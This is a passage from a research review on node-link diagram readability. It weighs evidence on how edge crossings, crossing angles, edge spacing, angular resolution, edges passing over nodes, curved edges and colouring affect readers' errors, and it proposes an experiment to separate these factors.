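The 2008 experiment used a set of parallel edges, which adds a second kind of closeness, between neighbouring edges. If the edges cut a path at angle *θ* and at intervals *c*, neighbouring edges are *c* sin *θ* apart. The table shows both kinds of closeness for edges that cut a path every 10 millimetres.

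| Crossing angle | Length of path within 2 mm of one crossing edge | Gap between neighbouring crossing edges |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90 degrees | 4.0 mm | 10.0 mm |
| 70 degrees | 4.3 mm | 9.4 mm |
| 50 degrees | 5.2 mm | 7.7 mm |
| 30 degrees | 8.0 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 10 degrees | 23.0 mm | 1.7 mm |

When edges cross the path at 10 degrees, the stretches where they run close to it overlap, and no point on the path is more than 0.9 millimetres from a crossing edge. At 90 degrees, a point halfway between two crossings is 5 millimetres from the edge on either side.

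The number of crossings belongs in the same equation. If *n* parallel edges cross a path of length *L* at even intervals, the gap between them is:

*d* = (*L*/*n*) sin *θ*

For a path of fixed length, an experimenter can choose any two of the angle, the spacing and the number of lines, and those two determine the third. Edges 10 millimetres apart cross the path every 10 millimetres at right angles, but only every 58 millimetres at an angle of 10 degrees. At 10 degrees, the path would therefore need to be almost six times as long to keep the same number of crossings, or have about a sixth as many crossings at the same length.

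### Results that fit both explanations

People were no slower with crossings at 70 degrees or more than with no crossings. This fits both the idea that lines at similar angles activate the same neurons and the spacing explanation. Going from 90 to 70 degrees lengthens the stretch where the lines are close together by only 6 percent, while going from 90 to 10 degrees makes it almost six times as long.

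The two explanations predict different curves at smaller angles. If the delay is proportional to the length of the close stretch, widening the angle from 10 to 30 degrees should remove 79 percent of the difference in delay between a 10-degree and a 90-degree crossing. If the delay is proportional to the share of neurons that respond to both lines, the same change should remove only 40 percent, according to the simplified calculation from the previous section. An experiment with several angles below 30 degrees could distinguish the two curves. The published description of the 2008 results, a relationship with a linear and a quadratic component, is too general to do so.

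Spacing could also explain why, in *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read*, a path's smallest crossing angle predicted performance better than its average angle. In the earlier example, one path had crossings at 80, 80, 80 and 8 degrees and the other had four at 60 degrees. The close stretches total about 20*g* on the first path, including 14*g* at the 8-degree crossing, and about 9*g* on the second. A reader who had trouble only with close lines would find the first path much harder, even if the angle itself made no difference.

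The experiments on crossing angle show that shallow crossings slow readers down, but not why. The reason may not matter in straight-line drawings, because widening the angle also separates the lines. It does matter for curved edges, which can cross at a right angle and then run side by side.

### The case against crossings

The evidence that more crossings cause more errors is older. Purchase (1997), in *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?*, showed 55 computer science students ten drawings of one network with 16 nodes and 28 edges. The drawings formed five pairs, each varying one property: the number of crossings, the number of bends in the edges, the symmetry, the smallest angle between edges at a node, or how closely the drawing followed a grid.

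For each drawing, students gave the length of the shortest path between two nodes, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would disconnect those two nodes, and the smallest number of edges whose removal would do so. With few crossings, they made an average of 0.29 errors on the three questions (about 10 percent) and took 66 seconds in total. With many crossings, they made 0.80 errors (about 27 percent) and took 140 seconds.

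More bends raised the average number of errors from 0.24 to 0.53, and the three properties other than bends and crossings had no significant effect on errors. Purchase concluded that crossings were "by far the most important" of the five properties.

The five properties ranked did not include crossing angle or edge spacing, so the ranking doesn't show whether crossings do harm by their number or by bringing lines close together. The ranking also depends on how strongly each property varied, and no common scale exists for comparing extra crossings with extra bends. Only one drawing had many crossings, so the effect of anything else unusual about that drawing would also be attributed to crossings.

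Crossings could have caused the increase in errors by making routes easier to miss, even if readers followed each edge correctly. To find out how many nodes or edges separate two points, a reader has to consider every route between them, and missing one gives a wrong answer.

A drawing with fewer crossings does not always look clearer. Huang and Huang reproduce two drawings of the same network from Mutzel, a graph-drawing researcher. One has 34 crossings and the other has 24, the fewest possible. In an informal evaluation, people thought the drawing with 34 had fewer crossings and was more readable.

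### Two hundred ordinary drawings

Huang and Huang directly compared the number of crossings with the crossing angle. It is hard to change one property of a layout without changing others, so they had a computer draw 200 random networks of 10 to 50 nodes and used statistics to separate the effects. The program used a spring layout, which treats edges as springs that pull connected nodes together while all nodes push each other apart.

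Thirty-two students looked for the shortest path between two red nodes in each drawing. Every problem had a single correct path of three to six edges, and the students had to find it by eye, without tracing it with the mouse. After each answer they rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale.

The table gives simple correlations, which ignore every other factor, and standardized effects from a regression that includes both angle and number. A standardized effect is the estimated change in the result, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

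| Measure | Correlation with average angle | Correlation with number of crossings | Standardized effect of angle | Standardized effect of number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.31 | −0.34 | 0.17 | −0.23 |
| Response time | −0.43 | 0.59 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Mental effort | −0.52 | 0.64 | −0.19 | 0.52 |

The number of crossings predicted response time better than the angle did. Each additional crossing added an estimated 0.21 seconds, and the angle had no significant effect once the analysis included the number of crossings. For accuracy, the two effects were closer in size and both were statistically significant, though the effect of angle only barely was. This differs from the controlled experiments, where small angles had a clear effect on time and no reported effect on errors.

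Angle and number together explained only 14 percent of the differences in accuracy between drawings, compared with 38 percent for response time. Most of the differences in accuracy therefore came from other sources, such as the length of the path, tempting wrong routes or chance.

The effects of crossing number and crossing angle were also hard to separate, because drawings with more crossings tended to have smaller angles (the published coefficients imply a correlation of about −0.6). The estimates therefore depend on the relatively few drawings that combined many crossings with large angles, or few crossings with small angles.

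### Why the average angle says little about spacing

These drawings avoid the artificial layout of the 2008 experiment but still confound angle with spacing. Huang and Huang measured the average crossing angle over the whole drawing but not the gaps between edges. If people did worse on drawings with smaller average angles, closer lines could be the reason.

The average angles also covered a narrow range, from about 60 to 80 degrees. Over that range, the length over which two crossing lines stay close together changes by only 14 percent. Huang and Huang acknowledge that earlier work had found the angle to matter least in this range, so its effect might have been larger in drawings with smaller crossing angles.

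A drawing can have a large average crossing angle and still contain very shallow crossings. In *Are Crossings Important for Drawing Large Graphs?*, Kobourov, Pupyrev and Saket (2014) ran two common layout programs 1,000 times each on nine networks, from different starting positions. For one network, a map of ingredients that appear together in recipes, the average crossing angle was roughly 52 to 60 degrees. But the smallest angles in their data ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 degrees.

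The repeated layouts also help explain why the number of crossings and their angle were so closely linked in Huang and Huang's study. When Kobourov and colleagues compared different layouts of the same network, the correlation between number and average angle was weak, between −0.3 and 0.3, for 15 of the 18 combinations of network and program. Huang and Huang compared different networks, and the larger ones probably had more crossings and smaller angles. Their regression did not include network size, so some of the apparent effect of crossings may come from having more nodes and edges to search.

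Because the correlations are weak, experimenters could generate many layouts of one network and select some with many steep crossings and others with few shallow ones. They would still need to measure the gaps along the path.

### Crowded near the path or crowded everywhere?

The 2002 study by Ware and colleagues that proposed a role for the crossing angle also tested whether crossings away from the path matter. As Dawson describes the results, the number of crossings on the shortest path helped predict how long people took to find it, and the total number in the drawing added nothing further. Path length and straightness mattered most. Together with the number of crossings and branches on the path, they explained 78 percent of the variance in response time.

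Körner and Albert reached a different conclusion in *Speed of Comprehension of Visualized Ordered Sets* (2002). They showed people hand-drawn diagrams of rankings, each with nine dots and ten lines, and asked questions such as whether someone would rather travel to London and Berlin than to Paris. According to Huang and Huang, people understood diagrams with crossings more slowly even when the path they needed had no crossings. Körner and Albert attributed the delay to the "general disarrangement" of the drawing.

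With only nine dots, almost every line is near the path, so the result may not apply to a large diagram with an untidy region far from where the reader is looking. The result also concerns speed, and a messy drawing could take longer to understand without causing anyone to switch edges.

Dawson proposed a level between the path and the whole drawing called the search set, meaning the routes people are likely to try before they find the right one. A computer model predicted these routes from simple rules, for example that people prefer edges heading toward the target. On average, the predicted routes contained 86 percent of the nodes that the twelve participants held the pen over.

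Dawson then used 120 of the drawings to test whether crossings on these routes improved predictions based on the correct path alone. The crossings explained a modest additional 1.8 percent of the variance in response time and 4.2 percent of the variance in errors.

Crossings on the correct path predicted errors poorly. By themselves they correlated moderately with the number of errors (0.42), but they did not contribute significantly once the analysis included the length of the path and how sharply it bent. If people often gave wrong answers because they switched edges at a crossing on the correct path, these crossings should have predicted errors better. The result suggests that many of the errors in this task had other causes, such as failed searches or slips on other routes.

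The search-set figure also partly reflects how many routes there were to try, because a crossing is counted once for each route it lies on. The total averaged 388 crossings, although a whole drawing averaged only 305.

The total number of crossings in a drawing predicted nothing in Dawson's data, but it also varied too little to have much chance of showing an effect. All the networks were the same size, and their totals ranged only from 195 to 434, while the search-set figure ranged from 6 to 1,382.

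### When the network grows

Measures of the whole drawing did much better in an experiment that varied the size of the network. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people for the shortest path in 42 drawings of networks with 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. The correct answer was always a number from one to six, and people could also answer "unsure".

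| Edges per node | Size from which most answers were wrong or "unsure" | Number of edges at that size |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100 nodes | 200 |
| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, people answered correctly about 17 percent of the time, no better than choosing one of the six numbers at random.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues combined accuracy, response time and people's own ratings into a single measure of difficulty. The total number of crossings explained 69 percent of the variance in this measure, and crossings on the shortest paths explained 47 percent. But the number of edges alone explained 70 percent. Larger networks have more nodes, edges and crossings, so the experiment can't show that the crossings made the task hard.

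Their measure of crossing angle doesn't separate the causes either. It subtracts each angle from 90 degrees and adds up the results, so it rises with both the number of crossings and how shallow they are. Ten crossings at 60 degrees score the same as four at 15 degrees. On the shortest paths, the measure explained slightly more of the difficulty than a simple count of crossings did (50 percent against 47), which is at most a hint that the angle adds something.

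These results seem to contradict those of Ware and colleagues, whose networks all had 42 nodes. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how much people had to search. In the earlier study, 93 percent of answers were correct, and people probably found the path quickly, so its own features mattered most. In the larger drawings, people looked at many other routes first. Dawson's idea of a search set leads to a similar explanation, in which the important features are those in the part of the drawing the reader has to search. That part may be a single path or nearly the whole drawing.

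Switching edges probably didn't cause most of the wrong answers in the largest drawings. Pupil size and most measures of brain activity rose as the task became harder, then fell for the hardest drawings. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think they fell because people had stopped trying. Someone who gives up and guesses will usually be wrong without having followed a wrong edge.

### Doubling the crossings in the same network

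Kobourov and colleagues studied the effect of crossings by comparing two drawings of the same network. For each of eight networks, they ran a layout program 10,000 times and kept the drawing with the fewest crossings and another with about twice as many. One network of 40 nodes and 100 edges had 139 crossings in one drawing and 259 in the other.

Sixteen people did four tasks with each drawing: finding the length of a shortest path, the node with the most edges, the neighbours of a node, and the neighbours that two nodes shared. They chose from several answers and could zoom in. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all four tasks.

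| Network | Fewer crossings | About twice as many | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 nodes, 1.5 edges per node | 93.7% | 92.9% | 0.8 points |
| 40 nodes, 2.5 edges per node | 94.5% | 85.9% | 8.6 points |
| 120 nodes, 1.5 edges per node | 89.1% | 89.0% | 0.1 points |
| 120 nodes, 2.5 edges per node | 83.5% | 77.3% | 6.2 points |

Kobourov and colleagues concluded that minimizing crossings matters less in large networks than in small ones. Across both densities, doubling the number of crossings significantly lowered accuracy in the small networks (by 4.7 percentage points) but not in the large ones (by 3.2 points, p = 0.06). These drops are similar in size, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that crossings matter less as networks grow.

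Density made a clearer difference. With 1.5 edges per node, doubling the crossings had almost no effect on accuracy, but with 2.5 it significantly reduced accuracy at both sizes. Nobody measured the gaps between edges, but a sparse drawing may leave enough space around them even with twice as many crossings. This would fit the idea that crossings cause errors mainly where lines are close together.

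The effect of crossings also depended on the task. In the large networks, more crossings made people significantly slower and less accurate at finding shortest paths but more accurate at finding shared neighbours, so the overall average partly hid the harm. The study suggests that crossings still matter for path tracing at 120 nodes.

The effects are small in absolute terms. Each person answered eight questions for each cell of the table, so a drop of 6.2 points means about one extra mistake for every two people. The experiment can't show whether people made that mistake by switching edges at a crossing, because all the answers were numbers or nodes that they could also get wrong by miscounting or missing an edge.

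People did much better in this experiment than in Yoghourdjian and colleagues' experiment, where 100 nodes and 200 edges were enough to make most answers wrong or "unsure". Differences between the tasks explain at least part of the gap. Yoghourdjian and colleagues placed the end nodes on opposite sides of the drawing and did not allow zooming, while only one of the four tasks in this experiment required people to find a path. Neither study gives a general limit on how many edges a diagram can have before people start to follow the wrong ones.

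### How to vary the three separately

*Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* describes it as almost impossible to change one property of a layout without changing the others. This is true of a whole network drawn with straight lines, but an experiment on wrong-edge errors can avoid the problem by using just a few edges and bending some of them.

The target could be a straight edge 200 millimetres long, with three distractor edges that each end at a different node. People would name the node at the end of the target. Each distractor would cross the target at 10 or 70 degrees and stay within 3 millimetres of it for about 12 or 36 millimetres. Bends make all four combinations possible:

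| Crossing angle | Close for about 12 mm | Close for about 36 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | Turns away steeply 5 mm from the crossing | Continues almost straight |
| 70 degrees | Runs alongside for 3 mm on each side | Runs alongside for 15 mm on each side |

If the angle causes the errors, people should make more of them at 10 degrees than at 70, however long the lines stay close. If the spacing causes them, people should make more errors when the lines stay close for longer, at either angle. The two could also act together, for example if a shallow angle increases errors only when the lines stay close afterwards.

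To test the number of crossings, either one or three of the distractors would cross the target, with 60 millimetres between crossings. The other distractors would remain in the display, at least 30 millimetres from the target, so that there are always three wrong nodes to choose from. Three crossings that each keep a distractor close to the target for 12 millimetres give the same total, 36 millimetres, as one long crossing. If the three short stretches cause more errors than the long one, the number of crossings matters independently of the total length. If the error rates are the same, the total length of close line may matter instead.

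Half of the drawings would also contain 60 extra edges, all more than 30 millimetres from the target. These would raise the density of the whole drawing without changing the edge density around the path. Any additional errors would support Körner and Albert's idea of general disarrangement. The experimenters should mark the starting node clearly, because the extra edges could otherwise cause delay by making that node harder to find.

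A straight target is easier to tell from a bent distractor than from a straight one, so every distractor should have the same number of bends, with any unneeded ones far from the target. A few drawings with only straight edges would show how much the bends reduce errors overall.

The experiment needs many trials because wrong-edge errors may be rare. Reliably detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 percent between two conditions takes about 430 trials in each, even if we ignore differences between people. With 40 people, each would do 11 trials in each of the 16 conditions, or 176 in all. Huang and Huang's participants completed 200 drawings in about 80 minutes.

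## Why do readers attach a line to the wrong node?

In the nine-node drawing, H has only one edge, which goes to G. But the edge from C to D passes through H, so three lines seem to leave it. If H is halfway between C and D, the lines toward C and G are only 7 degrees apart, and a reader may take them for a single edge. A reader looking for H's neighbors can therefore get the answer wrong without switching edges while tracing.

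The two problems tend to cause opposite mistakes. Edges that meet at a narrow angle can make a reader miss a connection, while an edge that passes a node can make the reader see one that does not exist.

### Edges that converge on a node

Angular resolution, the smallest angle between two edges that meet at the same node, determines how far from the node those edges separate. As with edges that cross, two straight edges that leave a node at an angle *α* are a gap *g* apart at a distance of *g*/sin *α* from the node's centre.

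| Angle between the edges | 1 mm apart after | 2 mm apart after | 5 mm apart after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 degrees | 11.5 mm | 22.9 mm | 57.4 mm |
| 15 degrees | 3.9 mm | 7.7 mm | 19.3 mm |
| 45 degrees | 1.4 mm | 2.8 mm | 7.1 mm |

The node covers the first few millimetres of each edge. If the node is a disc with a radius of 4 millimetres, two edges that meet at 45 degrees are 2.8 millimetres apart when they emerge from it. Two that meet at 5 degrees are only 0.35 millimetres apart, so if the lines are half a millimetre thick, they look like one line that forks farther out.

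Both branches of the fork connect to the node, so a reader who follows the wrong one still reaches a true neighbour, though not the intended one. But a reader who doesn't notice the fork misses a neighbour. Narrow angles should therefore cause more errors when people count or list a node's neighbours than when they only need some route through it.

Narrow angles are unavoidable at nodes with many edges. The software that *PREVis* used to score drawings defines the ideal angle at a node as 360 degrees divided by the number of edges, which is 15 degrees for 24 edges. *A Coloring Algorithm for Disambiguating Graph and Map Drawings* by default treats two edges as easy to confuse if the angle between them is less than 15 degrees. Angles in real drawings are usually even narrower, because a node at the margin has all its neighbours on one side. For example, 17 edges spread over a half circle are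 on average only 11 degrees apart.

Widening the angles at nodes can conflict with other layout goals. Dwyer (2009) notes that some layout methods avoid all crossings but have very poor angular resolution. In *Graphs with large total angular resolution*, Aichholzer, Korman and colleagues (2019) proved that, apart from a few small exceptions, a straight-line drawing of a network with *n* nodes can have every angle above 60 degrees, at both nodes and crossings, only if the network has at most 2*n* − 6 edges. Dawson's networks had 75 nodes and 150 edges, which is over the limit of 144, so no straight-line layout could have kept all their angles above 60 degrees.

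### Errors in counting edges

Designers tried to widen the angles between edges before they had much evidence that it helped. *Maximizing the Total Resolution of Graphs* (2010), for example, presents a layout method based partly on the view that a drawing may be harder to read when its edges are too close together, especially if they share a node.

Some evidence comes from an eye-tracking study of sixteen people in which Huang varied the crossings on a path. The participants also looked for the node with the most edges in each drawing.

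| Drawing | Wrong answers | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|
| No crossings on the path | 0 of 16 (0%) | 16.4 s |
| Crossings near 90 degrees | 1 of 16 (6.25%) | 20.0 s |
| Crossings at small angles | 4 of 16 (25%) | 23.2 s |

Huang judged by eye that the last two drawings had the worst angular resolution, and suggested that this made the edges harder to count. Participants said crossings did not affect them in this task, which fits that explanation. But Huang did not measure the angles, and people seemed to check the nodes in no particular order, so some may never have looked at the right node.

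The numbers are also very small. Four people failed with the third drawing and none with the first. If the drawings were equally hard, each of those four would have been equally likely to fail with either, and the chance of all four failing with the same drawing would be one in eight.

The study of edge colouring in *A Coloring Algorithm for Disambiguating Graph and Map Drawings* also suggests that crowded edges are hard to tell apart. Twelve people estimated how many neighbours a marked node had, and their errors were larger at nodes with more neighbours. Several of those who made the most errors said the angles between the edges were too small for them to tell how many there were. However, people also have more chances to lose count at a node with 17 neighbours.

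The same people also judged whether two marked nodes shared an edge. With plain black edges, they got 14 of 48 answers (29 percent) wrong. They didn't have to find a route and had almost nothing to count, so most of the mistakes probably came from misreading the lines. They could have misread them at a node, at a crossing or between parallel edges.

### Why Purchase found no effect

Purchase tested the angles between lines at a node directly and found no significant effect. Two of the ten drawings in the 1997 experiment differed mainly in these angles, scoring 0.62 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 means every node has the best possible angles. The 55 students averaged 0.36 errors on three questions with the wider angles and 0.38 with the narrower ones, or about 20 and 21 wrong answers out of 165. They were slightly faster with the narrower angles (68 seconds against 77), a difference Purchase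 attributed to chance.

The difference in tasks explains part of the conflict with Huang's result. In Huang's task, a reader who mistook two edges for one could pick the wrong node. None of Purchase's three questions directly asked people to count a node's edges. Someone looking for a path can safely overlook an edge that isn't on the shortest path.

But one of the questions was how many edges someone would have to remove to disconnect two nodes, and answering it can depend on counting the edges at one of them. If one of the two nodes has only two edges, removing both will cut it off. A reader who sees those two edges as one will answer "one" when the correct answer may be "two". If narrow angles often caused this mistake, the students should have made more errors.

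The angles may not have been narrow enough to increase errors. Nodes in Purchase's network had 3.5 edges on average, so the ideal angle, with edges evenly spaced, was about 103 degrees. If the score is roughly the smallest angle as a share of that ideal, the smallest angle at a typical node in the narrower drawing was about 16 degrees. Two edges at that angle are 2 millimetres apart 7 millimetres from the node. The drawing with wider angles also had somewhat more bends, which raised errors elsewhere in the experiment and could have hidden a small benefit from the wider angles.

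Purchase's result is good evidence that narrow angles don't have a large effect on how people answer questions about paths and connections in a small, sparse network. Huang's result is only weak evidence that narrow angles cause errors when people count the edges at a node.

Later work has not settled the matter. *A Coloring Algorithm for Disambiguating Graph and Map Drawings* cites a test of Lombardi drawings, which use curved edges to make the angles at every node equal. People preferred these drawings but did better with straight-line ones, even at finding neighbours, where wide angles should help most. The harm from the curves may have outweighed the benefit of the angles.

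Huang, Huang and Lin (2011), in *Aesthetic of angular resolution for node-link diagrams*, wrote that nobody had yet validated angular resolution with human readers, and reported doing so with experimental data. Huang, Eades and colleagues (2013), in *Improving multiple aesthetics produces better graph drawings*, found that people performed better with a layout that widened the angles at both nodes and crossings, so either change could explain the gain.

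### Edges that pass a node

An edge passes clear of a node only if it stays farther from the node's centre than the node's radius. Bekos, Gronemann and colleagues (2020), in *Grid Drawings of Graphs with Constant Edge-Vertex Resolution*, studied drawings in which every edge stays at least one node radius from the centre of every node it does not connect. They treat edges as having no width. A real line at exactly that distance would touch the node's rim and could seem to end there, so in practice the distance has to be larger.

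Keeping edges away from nodes takes space. Bekos and colleagues placed nodes of a fixed size on a grid and considered a star, a network in which one central node has an edge to every other node. In a compact drawing, some outer nodes lie behind others as seen from the centre, so the edge to a far node runs through a nearer one. They proved that the area needed to avoid this grows at least with the square of the number of nodes.

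Ordinary layout programs often let edges pass over nodes. Dawson counted an average of 71 overlaps per drawing, or about one for every two edges, and seems to have been the first to test whether they predict errors in path tracing. Errors had almost no correlation with the total number of overlaps in a drawing (0.04) but a moderate one with the number on the correct path (0.48). The overlaps on the correct path explained a further 3.3 percent of the variance in errors once the analysis included the path's length, bends and crossings. Edge crossings on that path did not improve the prediction.

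On the routes people were likely to try, the correlation between errors and the number of edges passing over nodes rose to 0.67. But drawings with many of these overlaps also had many edge crossings on the same routes, and the two counts were so closely related that Dawson kept only crossings in the final analysis. Some of the errors this analysis links to crossings may therefore come from overlaps.

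### What the halos did

In Dawson's drawings, a node's own edges crossed the white halo around it, while passing edges left a gap on either side of the node. Some participants still said it took extra effort to notice when an edge only passed a node. False connections were especially troublesome when they continued a real edge from the start or the goal. In one trial, a participant went from the start to a neighbouring node and then to the goal, although no edge joined that neighbour to the goal. The participant later returned to the same neighbour and checked around it before trying another route.

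One possible reason is that the gap is small and the pieces of line on either side still point straight at the node. In the contour experiments, people easily linked separate patches that lined up, even away from the centre of gaze. A reader may join the line to the node in the same way unless they look directly at the gap.

The opposite mistake is to see two edges that end at a node as one edge that passes it. Dawson suspected that the three participants made this mistake when they missed the turn toward the goal. They may have seen a straight line through several nodes as a single step, and so never considered the other edges at the nodes in between.

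All the drawings had halos, so the study can't show how many errors they prevented.

### What AmbiguityVis measures

Software can also mark places where a drawing might mislead. *AmbiguityVis* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that calculates several measures from the positions of nodes and edges.

| Possible source of confusion | What AmbiguityVis computes |
|---|---|
| Overlapping nodes | Number of other nodes that overlap each node |
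| Edge crossings | Number of crossings on each edge |
| Crossing angle | Difference between each crossing angle and 70 degrees |
| Edges passing nodes | Number of edges that run under or over each node without joining it |
| Edge length | How far down the list of nearest nodes a connected node comes |
| Overlapping groups | How mixed the groups are in the area around each node |
| Bundled edges | How much longer each curved edge is than a straight one |
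| Nodes merged into one symbol | Number of nodes and edges inside, edges to other groups, and density |

The edge-length measure is based on the assumption that readers expect nearby nodes to be connected. If a node in a drawing of 100 nodes has four edges, a neighbour among its four nearest nodes scores zero, while a neighbour that is only the 52nd nearest scores (52 − 4)/(100 − 4), or 0.5. The program also scores the edge from its other end and averages the two scores.

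One measure of how much groups overlap is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of nearby nodes that belong to each group. It is 0 if the nodes all belong to one group and 1 if they are split equally between two groups. A second measure counts the nodes around a given node that belong to a different group, with more weight on closer nodes.

AmbiguityVis shows most of these measures as a heatmap in six steps from white to dark blue. Each value colours the area around its node or crossing, and nearby values add up, so many mild problems close together can look as bad as one severe problem. For edge length, the program can also shade the edges from white to black. It shows the contents of merged nodes as bar charts.

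AmbiguityVis addresses false attachment with its measure for passing edges. In a drawing of a neural network with 297 nodes and 2,148 edges, this measure revealed nodes that lay on two or three edges they did not belong to. But AmbiguityVis does not measure the angles between edges at a node, so it does not count edges that leave a node 5 degrees apart as a problem in themselves. It also scores crossings by how far their angle is from 70 degrees, so it rates a right-angle crossing no better than one at 50 degrees.

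Wang and colleagues tested the program with case studies and interviews with two experts, but nobody checked the colours against readers' mistakes. One expert looked for problems in three drawings, first without the program and then with it. She said the highlighted regions matched her own judgement and included some she might have missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measures still need testing with human readers. A dark patch therefore shows where lines and nodes overlap, not how often people go wrong there. Dawson's correlations give some independent support to the count of passing edges, at least for edges on or near the reader's route.

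A measure in *Edge-Path Bundling* would be easier to check because it identifies which end nodes a reader might confuse. It divides the drawing into small squares and finds edges that run close together in nearly the same direction. For each pair, it determines which end of one edge a reader could mistake for which end of the other. An experimenter could ask people to name the node at the end of an edge and compare their wrong answers with the predicted ones.

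## Which changes to a drawing reduce wrong-edge errors?

A designer who knows where readers might go wrong can move the lines, bend them, make them look different or let readers hide the ones they don't need. Most experiments on these changes did not separate wrong-edge errors from search errors.

### Layouts with larger crossing angles

Eades, Huang and Hong (2010), in *A Force-Directed Method for Large Crossing Angle Graph Drawing*, extended the ordinary spring layout with a force that turns crossing edges toward a right angle. When two edges cross at an angle *θ*, it moves all four of their end nodes with a strength of:

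*k* cos *θ*

Here *k* is a constant. The force is almost *k* at 7 degrees, about 0.7*k* at 45 degrees and zero at 90, so it is strongest at the shallowest crossings.

Each end node moves parallel to the edge that crosses its own. In the nine-node drawing, A would move right and slightly up, and B left and slightly down, while E and F would move horizontally toward each other. If all four moved 20 millimetres, the crossing angle would grow from 7 to 21 degrees, but both edges would shrink to about half their length. The springs resist this shortening, so the final layout balances a wider crossing angle against edge length.

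Eades and colleagues compared the layouts on five kinds of networks. The added force raised the average crossing angle in a typical drawing by 3 to 6 degrees, but computing the layout took about 4 to 13 times as long. The angles at nodes narrowed slightly, but not reliably. Widening the crossing angles can conflict with widening the angles at nodes, because two edges that leave the same node cannot both cross a third edge at right angles.

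Eades and colleagues did not test the drawings on readers. Even without the added force, the average crossing angles were above 60 degrees, a range in which the angle seems to matter least. A higher average also does not guarantee that the shallowest crossings improved.

A later version, described in *Improving multiple aesthetics produces better graph drawings*, adds another force that spreads the edges around each node. Forty-three students looked for shortest paths in 100 networks, each drawn once with this layout and once with an ordinary spring layout. They answered 89.5 percent correctly with the new layout and 87.1 percent with the ordinary one, and took an average of 13.9 seconds instead of 15.8. Both differences were statistically significant. The students made about a fifth fewer errors with the new layout.

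The wider angles may not have caused the improvement. Across the 6,138 networks that supplied the test drawings, the new layout increased the average crossing angle only from 65.8 to 69.1 degrees, but it reduced the average number of crossings from 31 to 23. At Huang and Huang's estimate of 0.21 seconds per crossing, eight fewer crossings would save 1.7 seconds, which is most of the time saved. Fewer crossings could also explain some of the gain in accuracy, as could better searching.

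### Curved edges

A curved edge can avoid a node, leave a node at a wider angle or cross another edge more steeply. But it is longer than a straight edge and keeps changing direction. *A User Study on Curved Edges in Graph Visualization* (Xu, Rooney and colleagues, 2012) reported two experiments on how curves affect readers.

In the first experiment, 28 people decided whether a path of two edges joined two marked nodes. The edges were straight, slightly curved or heavily curved, while the nodes stayed in the same places. In the second experiment, 65 people answered the same question and did three other tasks, but each person saw only one kind of edge. The circular arcs of a Lombardi layout replaced the heavy curves.

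| | Straight | Slightly curved | Heavily curved | Lombardi arcs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment, correct | 84.5% | 82.4% | 67.5% | – |
| First experiment, average time | 5.2 s | 6.4 s | 7.3 s | – |
| Second experiment, same question, correct | 86.1% | 90.5% | – | 80.4% |
| Second experiment, all tasks, average time | 9.2 s | 12.8 s | – | 8.7 s |

Heavy curves led to more errors. The drawings with heavy curves did not have significantly more crossings than those with slight curves, so the number of crossings doesn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues think path length and how sharply the path turns at each node matter more.

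The results for slight curves are inconsistent. They had no reliable effect on accuracy in the first experiment, but in the second they produced significantly more correct answers to the same question than straight edges. Each group saw a different kind of edge, so the people who saw the slight curves may have been better at the task. Across all four tasks, accuracy did not differ reliably between the three kinds of edges.

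Purchase, Hamer and colleagues also tested circular arcs in *On The Usability of Lombardi Graph Drawings* (2012). Sixty-nine people each answered questions about 72 drawings. Some drawings had straight edges in a spring layout, some had arcs but kept the spring layout's node positions, and some had arcs and a layout that could also move the nodes. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

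| Task | Straight edges | Arcs, nodes kept in place | Arcs, nodes moved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of the shortest path | 8.2% | 12.1% | 23.9% |
| Number of shared neighbours | 19.0% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Which of three nodes has the most edges | 14.0% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| All tasks | 13.7% | 20.0% | 19.9% |

When the layout drew edges as arcs and could also move the nodes, people made about half as many mistakes in choosing the node with the most edges. This is stronger evidence that spreading edges around a node helps people count them than Huang's result, which rested on a handful of wrong answers. But the same layout almost tripled the errors on shortest paths. Moving the nodes may have caused much of that increase, because arcs between nodes in their original places did not reliably raise errors on that task.

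People's preferences had almost no correlation with their errors. They liked the arcs with the nodes kept in place best, but made almost 50% more mistakes with them than with straight edges. In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, 50 of the 65 participants found straight edges the most attractive, so designers can't assume that readers will like curves.

Purchase and colleagues also interviewed eight participants. Several said that in all three layouts they had trouble telling whether an edge ended at a node or passed through it. Curving the edges does not prevent false attachment unless the layout also routes them around the nodes.

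### Different colours for lines that readers might confuse

If A–B is red and E–F is blue, a reader can find the right line beyond the crossing by its colour, even though both lines point in almost the same direction. A reader who switches to the wrong line should also be more likely to notice.

The program in *A Coloring Algorithm for Disambiguating Graph and Map Drawings* first lists every pair of edges that a reader might confuse. It then chooses the colours so that the most similar pair on the list is as different as possible:

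maximize the smallest value of ‖*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ‖ over all listed pairs (*i*, *j*)

Here *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the colours of the two edges, and the bars stand for the distance between those colours in a colour space. Edges that readers are unlikely to confuse can share a colour, which leaves more distinct colours for the others.

The list depends on the program's thresholds. By default, the list includes edges that cross at less than 15 degrees, so A–B and E–F would get different colours. It includes parallel edges only if the gap between them is less than 1 percent of the longer edge's length. The gap between B–C and F–G is about 6 percent of their length, so the program could give them the same colour even though a reader might drift from one to the other.

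Twelve people tested the program with both coloured and black drawings of a small social network. When asked whether two marked nodes shared an edge, they answered wrongly 14 of 48 times with the black drawings and 4 of 48 times with the coloured ones. The difference was statistically significant and is fairly direct evidence that colour helps people see where an edge goes.

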